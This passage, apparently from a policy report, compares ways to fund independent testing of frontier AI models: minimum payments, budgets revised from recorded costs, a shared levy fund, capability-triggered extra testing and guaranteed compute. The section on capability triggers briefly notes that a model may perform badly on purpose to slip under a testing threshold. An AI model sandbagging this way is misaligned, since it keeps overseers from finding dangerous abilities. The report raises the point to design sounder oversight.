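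If the percentage expired before lawmakers agreed on a replacement, evaluators could lose their income overnight. The rule could prevent this by keeping the payment at the last year's dollar amount until a new budget took effect. Evaluators would still have a reason to press for a decision, because the payment would no longer grow with the industry.

A temporary minimum is the best choice if lack of money now limits evaluation and someone is responsible for collecting cost records before the minimum expires. It would achieve little if developers continued to give evaluators four days and restricted access. The percentage also has to be low enough for the available evaluators to use the money well.

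### Revision from recorded costs

A regulator could start with the mixed rule and recalculate the payments every year from what the work actually cost. Suppose the $2 billion developer pays $20 million in the first year. Evaluators spend $14 million. They also list $3 million of planned tests that they could not finish because they ran out of time. With a 20 per cent reserve, the next budget would be:

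($14 million + $3 million) × 1.2 = $20.4 million

Without the unfinished work, the budget would be $16.8 million, and the first year's shortage of time would become a permanent cut.

Records from developers of different sizes would also help to settle how the need grows. If the testing cost $7 million at the $200 million developer and $90 million at the $40 billion one, then:

b = ln(90 ÷ 7) ÷ ln(40,000 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.48

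A regulator that found a value near 0.5 could keep a formula like the mixed rule. A value near 0 would support spending about the same on each developer, and a value near 1 would support a flat percentage. Two developers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but there are only about five at the frontier, so a regulator would need several years of records from each.

Revising a binding rule takes time. Khan points out that an American regulator has to invite public comments and give reasons for each change. She regards this as useful protection, because the most technically capable company could influence an institution that can freely update its standards. One way to reduce the delay is to put the formula in the original rule. The regulator could then update the figures each year and would need the full procedure only to change the formula.

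This design is the best choice if testing is similar enough from year to year for past costs to predict future ones, and if the records are honest. Evaluators would gain from overstating their costs or listing unnecessary tests as unfinished work, and developers from delaying tests until the evaluators gave up on them. An outside auditor could check the invoices, but judging whether a missing test was necessary would take an expert.

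### One percentage paid into a common fund

The flat rule fails in the first comparison partly because each developer's payment covers only its own testing. Together, the three developers spend $42.2 billion and need $60 million of testing. A levy of about 0.14 per cent would be enough if the money went into a common fund that paid the cost of each evaluation.

| Developer | Pays at 0.14% | Receives in testing |
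|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $0.3 million | $20 million |
| $2 billion | $2.8 million | $20 million |
| $40 billion | $57 million | $20 million |

A reserve of 20 per cent would raise the levy to 0.17 per cent. The percentage would then determine only who pays, with testing assigned from a list of necessary work. A model that is cheap to develop but dangerous could be tested thoroughly without a $20 million bill for its developer, which also answers much of Khan's concern about start-ups.

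The largest developer would pay for most of its smaller rivals' testing and might reasonably object. Defenders of the design could reply that this developer has the most to lose if a competitor's accident leads to stricter rules for everyone, but it would probably still prefer to pay only for its own testing. The design therefore works best if the levy is compulsory. It also needs a fund that can judge competing requests without favouring its largest contributor.

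ARI proposes a more limited arrangement, in which developers' examination fees pass through a fund run by the regulator, so that developers do not pay verifiers directly. The fund would not make testing cheaper for small developers unless the regulator also redistributed the money.

### Extra testing when capability rises

Another design funds basic testing of every model and adds money when a model crosses a capability threshold or causes an incident. If the basic test cost $2.4 million and one model in five needed the high budget of $14 million instead, the average would be about $4.7 million per model. Testing every model at the high budget would cost about three times as much.

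*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, uses a similar "if-then" approach to AI research done by AI systems. If a threshold were crossed, and only then, developers would face incentives to move resources from the riskiest activities to AI applications or safety work. This is not a proposal for an evaluation budget, but the same kind of condition could release evaluation money. Gan similarly suggests that compute shares could change when a model reaches an observable milestone.

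Under ARI's plan, an incident report or a whistleblower's disclosure could also trigger an extra examination. Brundage and colleagues want reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and they want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They also define four levels of assurance, with auditors relying less on what the company tells them at the higher levels. The lowest would be the baseline for frontier AI in general, and the developers closest to the state of the art would soon have to meet the second. The two highest are not yet feasible, so the budget for them would have to start with research.

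This approach matches spending to danger better than a constant share does. The AI Futures Project criticises constant compute shares because it calculates that they slow AI development mostly at relatively low capability levels, although the risk is greater later. A constant evaluation share could likewise pay for too much routine testing now and too little when a model has dangerous new abilities.

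Capability triggers are hard to apply because someone has to test a model to learn whether it needs more testing. A cheap first test may miss a dangerous ability, especially if the model performs badly on purpose or the evaluator allows too few tokens. The developer also has a reason to keep the score just below the threshold. Capability triggers are therefore the best choice only if the first test is reliable and independent evaluators run it. Evaluators also must pay trained staff to be on call even in years when no model crosses the threshold. A fixed payment would suit that cost better than a fee for each test.

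### Guaranteed compute

A developer could also guarantee evaluators a set amount of computing instead of its value in dollars. This would protect them from price increases, and nobody would have to decide what a donated token was worth. It could cost the developer less than giving cash.

A useful guarantee of tokens has to cover speed as well as quantity, because a developer could otherwise supply every promised token too slowly for evaluators to finish testing before release. The middle budget for one model includes about $1 million of tokens from the model under test, or 100 billion tokens at the assumed price. Evaluators would need 69 days to use them at 1 million tokens a minute, or seven days at 10 million.

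The guarantee would also have to specify which model evaluators can use. They may need an unreleased version, an earlier checkpoint or a copy without safeguards, and tokens for the public version can't replace these. Goyal and colleagues argue that anyone writing rules for audits should consider access, data and compute together, in relation to what each audit is meant to find out.

In-kind compute is the best addition to a budget if evaluators have enough staff but are limited by the price or supply of tokens. It would suit long hacking tests, where larger token allowances still reveal new abilities. It would have done little for the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, who were short of staff time rather than tokens. Evaluators would also have to use the developer's computers, where the company may be able to see their private test questions. The agreement would therefore need to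 restrict who could read the evaluators' records and prohibit the developer from training on them.
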